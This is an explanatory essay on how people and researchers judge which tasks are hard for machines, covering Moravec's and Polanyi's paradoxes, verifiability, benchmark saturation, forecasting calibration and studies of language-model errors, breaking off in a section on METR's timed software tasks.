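# How people judge which tasks are hard for machines, and how breakthroughs change those judgements

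## What it means for a task to be hard for a machine

In January 2016, Silver and Hassabis (2016) of Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaGo* that experts had predicted it would take at least ten more years for a computer to beat one of the world's top professionals at the board game Go. Their program, AlphaGo, had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil the previous October.

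People often make judgements like the one about Go, and they base important decisions on them. A student choosing a profession relies on some view of what machines will soon be able to do and what they will remain unable to do, and so does a ministry drafting a law. Psychologists, computer scientists and professional forecasters have studied where such views come from, how often they turn out right, and whether and how people revise them after a surprise. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because "hard for a machine" and "machines cannot do it" each have several meanings.

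### Three meanings of "cannot"

Someone who says that machines cannot do X may mean that today's systems fail at X. They may be predicting that no system will do X for some stated period, such as ten years. Or they may mean that no machine could ever do X, however well people built it.

Saying that machines cannot do a task now, will not do it for a long time, or can never do it are three different claims, and each needs different evidence. A test can show that machines fail now, at least for the systems tested and the way the testers used them. Only waiting can show whether success is a long time away. The claim that machines can never do the task needs a proof, and a single success refutes it. If machines can never do a task, they will not do it soon, and if they will not do it soon, they cannot do it now. The reverse inferences require a further assumption about how fast machines change.

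A task that machines currently fail at isn't necessarily hard for them, since they may fail only because nobody has tried to build a machine for it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of AI researchers, therefore asked when tasks would become "feasible". It defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to.

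Some tasks really are impossible for a given machine, and the mathematician Alan Turing discussed an example in an essay on machine intelligence, Turing (1950). Any digital computer set to answer yes-or-no questions, even one with unlimited storage, will fail on some question about a second machine. The question describes the second machine and asks whether it will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If the second machine is chosen so that it does, roughly, the opposite of whatever the first one predicts, the first machine must either answer wrongly or give no answer. Turing accepted the theorem but not the conclusion that people are therefore superior. He pointed out that another machine may correctly answer a question that the first cannot, and that no one had proved that the human mind is free of similar limits.

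Most claims that machines will "never" do something are not based on a theorem. Turing listed some he had heard, including that machines would never have a sense of humour, learn from experience, or do anything really new. He thought people generalised from the machines they had seen, which were each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He also discussed Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines of her day and that her remark left open what later ones might do.

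Generalising from past machines can be reasonable, and there is often little other evidence. It works as long as the next machine is of the same kind.

### Three kinds of system

A **hand-written program** follows rules that people have spelled out. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used brute force to search through enormous numbers of possible continuations. People judge whether a program like this can do a task by asking whether anybody can write down the steps and whether the computer can finish them in time. Go looked very hard by this standard, because Silver and Hassabis put its search space at more than a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) times that of chess.

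To build a **system trained for one task**, engineers write a learning procedure instead of rules for the task. AlphaGo's designers first trained a network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. They then had versions of the network play thousands of games against each other and strengthened the choices that led to wins, a method called reinforcement learning. A second network learned to estimate the winner from any position. During a game, a search program used the first network to consider only promising moves and the second to avoid playing every line out to the end. This approach depended on a supply of examples and a clear score, and it produced a system that could only play Go.

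Developers train a **large language model** on a very large amount of writing to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The user states a task in ordinary words, and the same model will attempt to translate a passage, fix a faulty computer program or answer an algebra question. Its limits are difficult to predict from its design. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write test problems for these models, advises trying each problem on capable models, because a task that its author thought hard often proves easy, or the reverse.

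These kinds overlap. AlphaGo contained a good deal of hand-written search code, and many language models now work inside ordinary software that lets them run commands and read the results.

People nevertheless carried expectations from one kind of system to the next. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto recalled in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that after Deep Blue's win, many assumed computers would in time triumph at any game. Brute force then failed at Go, which was a good reason to expect little from more brute force but a much weaker reason to expect little from a trained network. An observer who had learned from AlphaGo's success could still have misjudged language models by assuming that every new skill would need its own training run and its own score.

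### Hard for people, hard for machines

*Human difficulty* is how hard a task is for people. One measure is the share who fail, so a question that 80% of candidates get wrong is harder than one that 10% get wrong. For longer work, the time a skilled person needs is a more useful measure. Kwa, West and colleagues timed professionals on tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Picking out which of four file names belongs to a certain type of program takes about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster takes 8 hours.

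These times depend on who does the task. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a set of repairs to METR's own software. The times also come only from successful attempts, and just 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on the two sets of longer tasks. A task can therefore have a fairly short working time even if many of the people who try it fail.

*Machine difficulty* can mean how often current systems fail at a task or how long it will take until some system succeeds. The two measures can rank tasks differently. A system may succeed next year at a task that every system fails now, while a task that systems already get right four times in five may take another decade to solve reliably.

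Human and machine difficulty can come apart on very small tasks. *Artificial Effort*, a paper from 2026, gave 23 language models the sort of chores that economists use to make volunteers work in experiments. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports perfect average accuracy on addition, which economists have treated as demanding, and names counting zeros, an undemanding job of visual search, among the tasks that play to the models' weakness. (Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement come easily to people but are hard to build into machines, is the best-known general statement of such a split.)

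A task that involves checking a great many cases can be easier for a machine than for a person. In July 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that had been open since 1939. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes another mathematician, Andrew Blumberg, who was unimpressed. He said that there are a great many polynomials, and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines. He may well be right, but he made this judgement after the answer was known.

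How hard a task *feels* is separate from how well it is done. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Perception of Difficulty* that researchers often measure difficulty for people by how much a group disagrees or how often it errs, but for a machine by how it spreads probability over the possible answers. In a sample of ten pictures, they found some on which people scored equally well but reported very different confidence, and others on which people were fairly sure but the image-recognition system was not. The sample is too small to prove much, but it illustrates why an average score for a whole task is a poor guide to any single case within it.

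Kwa and colleagues joined the two difficulties in one formula. If a task takes skilled people a time $t$, the chance that a given system completes it is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The numbers $h$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the system's successes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the system's *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The size of $\beta$ shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer for people. If human working time had no bearing on machine failure, $\beta$ would be near zero and the horizon would mean nothing. Readers often take a horizon of two hours to mean that the system can run unattended for two hours, a mistake that *The Customer Is the Builder*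 (2026) warns against. The clock measures the human, and the machine may finish in minutes.

### Benchmarks, saturation and milestones

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Leading models now score above 90% on it (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026), so test-writers have had to produce harder questions.

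A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get $R$, then computing $e^{-R^2}$. A value near 1 means the leading systems are indistinguishable.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%. Akhtar and colleagues count only the square root of the number of questions in a large test, so this one counts as 100. The uncertainty is then about 4 percentage points, $R$ is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which they class as high saturation. Counting all 10,000 questions would reduce the uncertainty to 0.4 points, raise $R$ to about 5 and bring the index down to practically zero. When the researchers varied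 this adjustment on real benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, but most benchmarks landed in a different category, so it is safer to say that one benchmark is more saturated than another than to call either one saturated.

Leading models can also tie at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A new kind of model may break the tie. Matching the human score is different from saturation, since models can exceed that score and still differ clearly from one another. Even full saturation shows that machines have mastered the underlying task only if the benchmark was a fair test of it.

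A *milestone* is a stated achievement whose date people can forecast, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students. The wording has to specify what counts as achieving it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems. Only 127 of the solutions came with code that guarantees their logical consistency, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In late November mathematicians were still trying to work out whether AI had solved one century-old problem, as Brumfiel reported in *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* (2026). Someone who accepts an announcement as enough could judge the forecast "AI will solve a famous open problem by 2026" true that day, while someone who waits for mathematicians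 to accept the proof would still be undecided.

### Reading probabilities and dates

Superforecasters are people chosen for their accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 a group of them gave a 2.3% probability to AI achieving gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. That result does not by itself prove the forecast wrong, because someone who gives 2.3% to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect two or three of them to happen.

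The proper test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, she is well calibrated at that level. She could achieve this by quoting the yearly average every day, so calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. AI forecasts are also harder to test because milestones tend to arrive together. One better training method can bring several of them forward at once, so ten missed forecasts may all result from the same mistake.

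Forecasters usually predict when something will happen by giving a median date, the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of happening. Grace and colleagues asked experts when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The experts' combined forecast in 2023 was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Since this leaves an even chance that it won't happen by 2047, "experts expect it in 2047" is a bad summary.

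A group's date also depends on how its members' answers are combined. Each respondent in that survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If half of a group were nearly sure of 2030 and the other half of 2080, the averaged curve would climb to about 50% in the early 2030s and then stay almost flat for forty years. The median date could fall almost anywhere in between and match nobody's opinion.

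The exact wording of a forecasting question also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented a figure of 23% from its panel of AI experts as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario fitted best, and the institute corrected its description after a critic objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can be very different, because if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

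### The kinds of evidence

Theories about which tasks suit machines give reasons, so they can be applied to tasks that nobody has tried yet. But people often base these theories on known successes and failures, and a loosely worded rule can be made to fit nearly any new result. Measured performance is firmer evidence, but it is narrow. Kwa and colleagues point out that test-writers often use artificial tasks and pick ones that current models fail, which biases the comparison with people. A score also describes only the systems tested and doesn't show how later ones will perform.

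Recorded predictions show what people said before the event, but a confident "never" that failed makes a better story than a dull forecast that came true, so more writers repeat it. Surveys ask many people the same question, but the answers change with its wording, and Grace and colleagues caution that experts in AI research are not necessarily experts in forecasting its progress.

Scored forecasts fix the wording in advance and count misses as well as hits, but they are slow. Three years after the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, only 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and only some of those concerned AI. Only controlled experiments let researchers show different people different evidence at random and see what changes their minds. But participants usually read about a machine's success on a screen and answer minutes later, and people may react quite differently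 when a machine has just started doing work in their own profession.

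## General rules about which tasks machines find hard

To judge how hard a task will be for machines when no machine has been tested on it, people need a rule that links difficulty to something they can already observe about the task. Researchers have proposed several such rules, mostly based on the machines of their day. Most of the rules became less accurate once engineers began building machines differently.

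### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. For example, getting a chess-playing robot to pick up a piece is harder than getting it to choose a move. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, conflicts with *human projection*, the assumption that what makes a task hard for people also makes it hard for machines.

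Moravec explained the pattern by evolution:

1. Natural selection has had about a billion years to improve perception and movement, and perhaps less than 100,000 years to improve abstract thought.
2. The longer selection has worked on a skill, the better the brain performs it and the less effort people feel.
3. An engineer who wants to reproduce a skill has to match whatever the brain has achieved.

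If this is right, machines should master reasoning long before seeing and walking, and forecasters should not assume that a task is easy for machines because it feels effortless to people.

The prediction was fairly accurate for hand-written programs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess when no program could reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph. The prediction was less accurate for trained networks. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012, and people then stopped citing it as an example of the paradox.

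Judging a task's difficulty for machines by the age of the skill alone also gives some wrong answers. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Epoch AI), points out that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore bases the argument instead on how little information the genome holds. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, while a network with as many connections as the brain has synapses, roughly 100 trillion, would need about 100 terabytes. The genome is too small to specify the strength of each connection, so it can specify only a general layout, a way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

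Erdil then estimates that this learning takes between $10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$ operations, assuming that the brain performs between $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$ operations a second and that a person lives about $10^9$ seconds before the age of 30. Leading AI systems use at least as much computation and much more data, but still do worse than people at some tasks. So the brain must have better learning methods for those tasks. Evolution should have refined these methods most where a skill is old and being better at it helped an animal leave more offspring. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it while the rest of its species is bad at it.

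Erdil also argues that the paradox surprises people because they judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers exceed the average one. Heavy selection leaves little variation, so nearly everybody walks well and walking looks easy. Forecasters can therefore use the gap between average and best performers after equal training: the larger it is, the earlier they should expect machines to take over the task. Erdil expected machines to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and parts of senior management. He expected the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate.

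AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fits his forecast for mathematics. Software barely tests the forecast, because language models were already writing code when he published it in December 2024. His measure is also hard to apply, because we have no common unit for comparing the gap between average and excellent chess players with the same gap among plumbers. He also allows that a shortage of training data can delay a task, so if AI became good at management or research later than his theory predicts, he could attribute the delay to missing data and keep the theory.

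### The tasks that the paradox leaves out

In his 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects what AI researchers find interesting. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering ancient scripts. They like to discuss tasks that are easy for only one of the two, such as football for people and searching the web for machines. Anyone who looks only at the tasks they discuss will see that those easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa.

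To see how strong this effect can be, suppose there are 400 tasks, split evenly among the four combinations, and researchers ignore 90% of the dull ones.

| Combination | All tasks | Tasks that researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 100 | 10 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for both | 100 | 10 |

Call the four counts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, from top to bottom. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is

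$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The correlation across all 400 tasks is zero, because the numerator is $100 \times 100 - 100 \times 100$. Across the 220 tasks under discussion, it is $(100 - 10{,}000)/12{,}100$, or about $-0.82$. Researchers would see a strong inverse relation produced entirely by their own taste in tasks.

The best defence of the paradox is that it doesn't require a negative correlation between what people find hard and what machines find hard. People who project their own difficulties onto machines expect a strong positive correlation, and the full set of 400 tasks doesn't show one. Half of the tasks that people find easy are hard for machines, so a forecaster learns nothing from knowing that a task is easy for people. That is enough to refute the many leading researchers who, in the early decades of AI, expected vision to be simple once machines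 could do algebra. They worked on both kinds of problem and made much faster progress on algebra, a difference that cannot be explained by which tasks people later chose to talk about.

The number 100 in each cell is also arbitrary. Nobody knows how to count tasks, since "judge the brightness of an image" could be one task or a thousand. Researchers can measure a correlation on a particular set of tasks, but the result depends on the choice of tasks.

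This reply supports the paradox as a warning against human projection, but not as a forecasting rule, and Narayanan's objection to that use is hard to answer. He thinks the paradox has encouraged false comfort about robots, because people assume that a hard problem will be solved slowly. Vision was a standard example of a hard problem until it improved quickly. He notes that the main ideas behind that improvement already existed when Moravec published his book, so even an expert could not tell from the task how much difficulty remained.

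### Skills that people cannot put into words

John Danaher wrote in a 2015 essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that faster computers may remove part of the obstacle that Moravec saw. He treated it as a separate problem that people often cannot explain how they do things. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was the skill of driving, which schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor named the problem Polanyi's paradox and applied it to the history of computers in the workplace. A summary of Autor's argument by Wladawsky-Berger (2014) gives speaking a language, riding a bicycle and recognising objects as other everyday examples.

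Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had turned this idea into a theory of jobs in their 2003 paper *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They reasoned that computers follow explicit instructions, and that programmers can write these only for work somebody understands well enough to spell out. They therefore expected computers to replace people in *routine* tasks but not in nonroutine ones. Driving through city traffic is routine in the ordinary sense for millions of people, but the three economists classed it as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules. Their theory fitted American data from 1960 to 1998, when labour moved away from routine tasks fastest in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

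In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) considered a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to process many sights and sounds at once, and they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules that would reproduce what he does. MIT News reported their broader forecast under the headline "Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write".

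The left turn did prove hard. In 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, still expected safe left turns to take another five to ten years, according to a Boston Globe report relayed in Eponymous Pickle's *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017). He said the hardest cases involved predicting what other people were thinking. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* describes an unprotected left as one of the hardest manoeuvres for any driver. But Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was testing cars on public roads within about six years of the book. In 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

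Levy and Murnane were arguably right about the rules, since nobody ever wrote down a complete set of instructions for turning left. Engineers instead trained networks on recorded examples, as AlphaGo's designers trained theirs on the moves of experts who couldn't fully explain their play. The argument failed because Levy and Murnane assumed that a machine needs instructions a person can state. This was true of hand-written programs, and in 2004 few people had seen anything else do useful work on such a scale.

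Some economists kept the premise for much longer. According to the summary of an article by DeLong (2019), published three years after AlphaGo, "robots cannot do what humans cannot tell them to do". By contrast, Karen Levy (2021), who was not one of the 2003 authors, argues in a draft on robot trucks that it now matters less whether a task is clearly definable and repeatable.

The rule still holds for tasks whose steps people can state in full. A programmer can usually automate these cheaply, as was already true of payroll in 1970. When people can't state the steps, a forecaster can conclude only that hand-written rules won't be enough, and that the system will need examples to learn from or some way to score its attempts.

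In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that machines could be trained to do many nonroutine tasks, including driving. They named three remaining bottlenecks: perception and manipulation in cluttered places, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to extend these labels to 702 occupations, using official ratings of how much each job needed abilities such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model classified 47% of American employment as at high risk of automation.

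The 47% was an estimate of the share of jobs that machines could technically do "perhaps over the next decade or two", though newspapers often reported it as a forecast of job losses. Employment figures therefore can't directly confirm or refute it. The bottlenecks are easier to check. Language models and image generators now produce stories, pictures and persuasive conversation, and Frey and Osborne acknowledged in a reappraisal about ten years later, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, that AI had made inroads into creative and social work. They expected in-person interactions to be safer from automation than those through a screen.

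Frey and Osborne, in their original list, and Erdil, in his forecast, all expected skilled handwork to remain hard to automate. They disagreed about art, which Frey and Osborne also considered hard to automate and Erdil expected to be automated early. Erdil had the advantage of writing after image generators appeared. Frey and Osborne's original labels depended on what a group of experts believed about machines in 2013, and the statistical model could only apply those beliefs more consistently to the other 632 occupations.

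### AI-completeness and the one-second rule

Computer scientists have also tried to identify tasks that no machine could do without general intelligence. They call such a task *AI-complete*, a term Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be converted into it efficiently. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for them all. Erik Mueller claimed in his 1987 doctoral dissertation that, likewise, solving any one AI problem would solve all the others.

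People have argued that there would be no good translation program until there was a generally intelligent machine. They reasoned that a translator sometimes has to know how the world works to choose the right word, and that there is no limit to the knowledge a sentence might require. A machine with all that knowledge could do much more than translate. People made similar arguments about computer vision and driving.

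Machines have since become useful at each of these tasks separately. Networks that label photographs cannot translate a sentence, and neither can the systems that drive taxis. The analogy with NP-completeness was always weak here, because mathematicians have proved that any NP-complete problem can be converted into any other, and nobody has proved this for vision and translation. Such a proof would need an exact mathematical statement of each problem, which many AI problems don't have.

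Defenders can say that machines have solved only restricted versions of these tasks, and that a perfect translator would still need general intelligence. This may be true, but it doesn't help forecasters much, because most of the useful work lies in the restricted versions, and no success can ever refute the claim if every success counts as restricted. Large language models do give the claim a different kind of support, though only some, since one training process made them better at translation, programming and answering questions at the same time.

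Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave business readers a simpler rule in 2016. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, AI can probably automate it now or soon. He was generalising from networks that learned from very many examples to map an input to a simple output, such as a photograph to a name. Quick judgements suit this method because people can label huge numbers of examples cheaply.

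Ng's rule nearly reverses Moravec's. People recognise a face in far less than a second, so Moravec's argument implied that this would be among the last things machines could do, while Ng's implied that it would be among the first. Each rule was fairly accurate for the machines its author knew. Moravec was looking at hand-written programs, which had no good way to recognise a face, and Ng was looking at networks trained on labelled pictures.

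Ng's rule has exceptions even among tasks that people do in an instant. A driver can see immediately that a pedestrian is about to step into the road, but Pratt thought machines would not make predictions of this sort until the 2020s. Readers also tended to infer that tasks needing longer thought were safe from automation, which Ng had not said. AlphaGo's success had already disproved this, since professional Go players may think for many minutes over a single move.

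### Answers that a computer can check

AlphaGo could practise because the rules of Go settle who has won. Several researchers have concluded from successes like this that reinforcement learning can work on any problem where an automatic check scores a model's attempts, as long as some attempts do better than others. The check needs to be automatic because human graders could not keep up with millions of attempts. If a model solves a kind of problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%, so it nearly always has a success to learn from.

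In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei stated the resulting rule in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five conditions. People must agree on what a good answer is. Each check must take seconds at most, and many checks must be able to run at once. The score must follow the answer's real quality closely, and it should rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

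Simple arithmetic shows why the last two matter. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 attempts right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. It will accept 198 wrong answers, so about two-thirds of the answers the model learns to imitate will be wrong. A ranking helps when success is very rare. If the chance of a full solution is one in a million, 500 attempts will almost certainly produce none, but a score for partial progress can still distinguish better failures from worse ones.

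Tasks differ greatly in how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. At the other extreme, Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anybody can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, compared this rule with the older one about routine tasks. He argued that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could *specify* the work, because people wrote programs by hand. He thought the best predictor now is whether a machine can *verify* the result, because training can then search for a program that nobody could write. This training requires that the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward. Karpathy expected fast progress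 in mathematics and code, and slower progress in creative work, strategic work, and work that depends on context and common sense. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying in December 2025 that training on automatically checked rewards had become a major new stage in building language models.

Narayanan reaches a similar view while arguing against Moravec. He says early reasoning programs worked only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and researchers wrongly concluded that reasoning in general was easy for machines. A system can play millions of games and learn the result of each, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good. He thinks this lack of feedback may limit legal reasoning in machines, and that gaps in medical knowledge limit both machines and doctors.

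Much of the recent record fits Wei's rule. Someone looking for a counterexample in mathematics, such as the one announced for the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, may have to search for a very long time but can test each candidate quickly. Wei's own evidence is weaker than it looks. He points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but this leaves hardly any hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Narayanan found the same selection problem in Moravec's paradox. It is also difficult to know how much progress machines have made on tasks that nobody can score.

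The rule predicts success better than failure, so a forecaster who assumes machines will fail at every task without a quick objective check will sometimes be badly wrong. Language models learned to write fluent letters and hold conversations mainly by imitating text, without any such check on what makes a good letter. Karpathy allows that skills without a check may still arrive through imitation or as a by-product of other training.

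People can also make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key for a competition problem or a good set of tests for a computer program. A forecaster who uses the rule therefore has to guess which checks people will build. In a later interview, according to a summary published by MarketNews, Karpathy added "training attention" as a second influence besides verifiability. This fits Narayanan's complaint that the record partly reflects what developers choose to work on.

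Wei predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. He could explain an unsolved problem by saying it was not solvable, but many such problems still open in 2030 would be strong evidence against his prediction.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

The rules so far sort whole tasks into easy and hard. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes finer predictions by considering the problem language models were trained to solve. Biologists study animals' abilities in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on buried food. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues expected this training to affect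 how the models perform on other tasks, even those with one correct answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

They expected models to do worse at rare tasks than at common ones of equal complexity, because a network learns more from more examples. They also expected models to do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine evidence with prior expectations, shows why:

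$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text in general. For example, when a model decodes a secret message, the coded letters might fit the correct word ten times better than some wrong word, but the wrong word might be fifty times more common. The wrong word would then be five times more probable than the correct one. If the model read the code perfectly, the wrong word would have zero probability, however common it was. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' mistakes should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they do it.

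In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, so a shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". All 25 shifts need the same procedure, so researchers used them to test whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. They told it which shift they had used and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would probably manage 2 as well. In a large sample of web text, the three most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13, the last because people use it to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three and below 3% on all the others.

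GPT-4 was also much less accurate when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of those whose words the researchers had replaced and scrambled. When it made errors, it often wrote something more familiar than the correct text. In one sentence, for example, it decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

Other tasks followed the pattern. GPT-4 correctly formed words from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as the reverse. To test whether reversing an order is harder in itself, the researchers had GPT-4 sort numbers, because texts mention ascending and descending order about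 equally often. It scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending.

Frequency did not fully explain the results. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that its training text may have differed from their sample. That is plausible, but it means that people who can't see the training text can make only rough predictions. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. They mostly asked for an answer directly, without the step-by-step prompting that often raises scores.

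That caution was justified. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. Anyone who had read the 2023 results as a list of things language models cannot do would by then have been wrong.

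The underlying pattern was weaker in o1 but still there. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% when the answer was least likely to 92% when it was most likely. The researchers suspected that the rare tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made some of them harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 again sorted better in alphabetical than in reverse order. Even when its accuracy was nearly equal, o1 sometimes generated more text for the rare version of a task. It scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, but generated far more text before giving the second-letter answers.

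Working in steps does not remove the influence of probability, because a model generates the steps as text too. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) studied this using single words in shift ciphers, and found that likely answers still had an advantage when models wrote out their reasoning.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and measured how probable the models made each possible shift. Random letters are no evidence for any particular shift, so a neutral decoder would treat all 26 options alike, including no shift. All three models had clear preferences, but these differed between models. This counts slightly against the idea that frequency in web text determines such preferences, since one would expect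 models trained on broadly similar text to share them.

These predictions apply to models that only generate text. McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers might overcome the remaining weakness by adding a component that runs code. A model could then write a few lines of Python to decode the message, and the same code would work equally well for a shift of 2 or 13.

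## Tests of whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty

The simplest test of whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty is to give people and machines the same tasks and compare the results. Researchers have done this with programming jobs, exam questions, office work, puzzles and household chores. Some found a strong link and others found almost none, and much of the disagreement comes from how they chose the tasks.

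### Timing people on software tasks

The best-known comparison is the one behind METR's time horizons. Kwa and colleagues made it in four steps:

1. They put together 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single actions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 were mostly software jobs that take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 were research problems on which people worked for eight hours.
2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits times that differ by multiples. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the length themselves.
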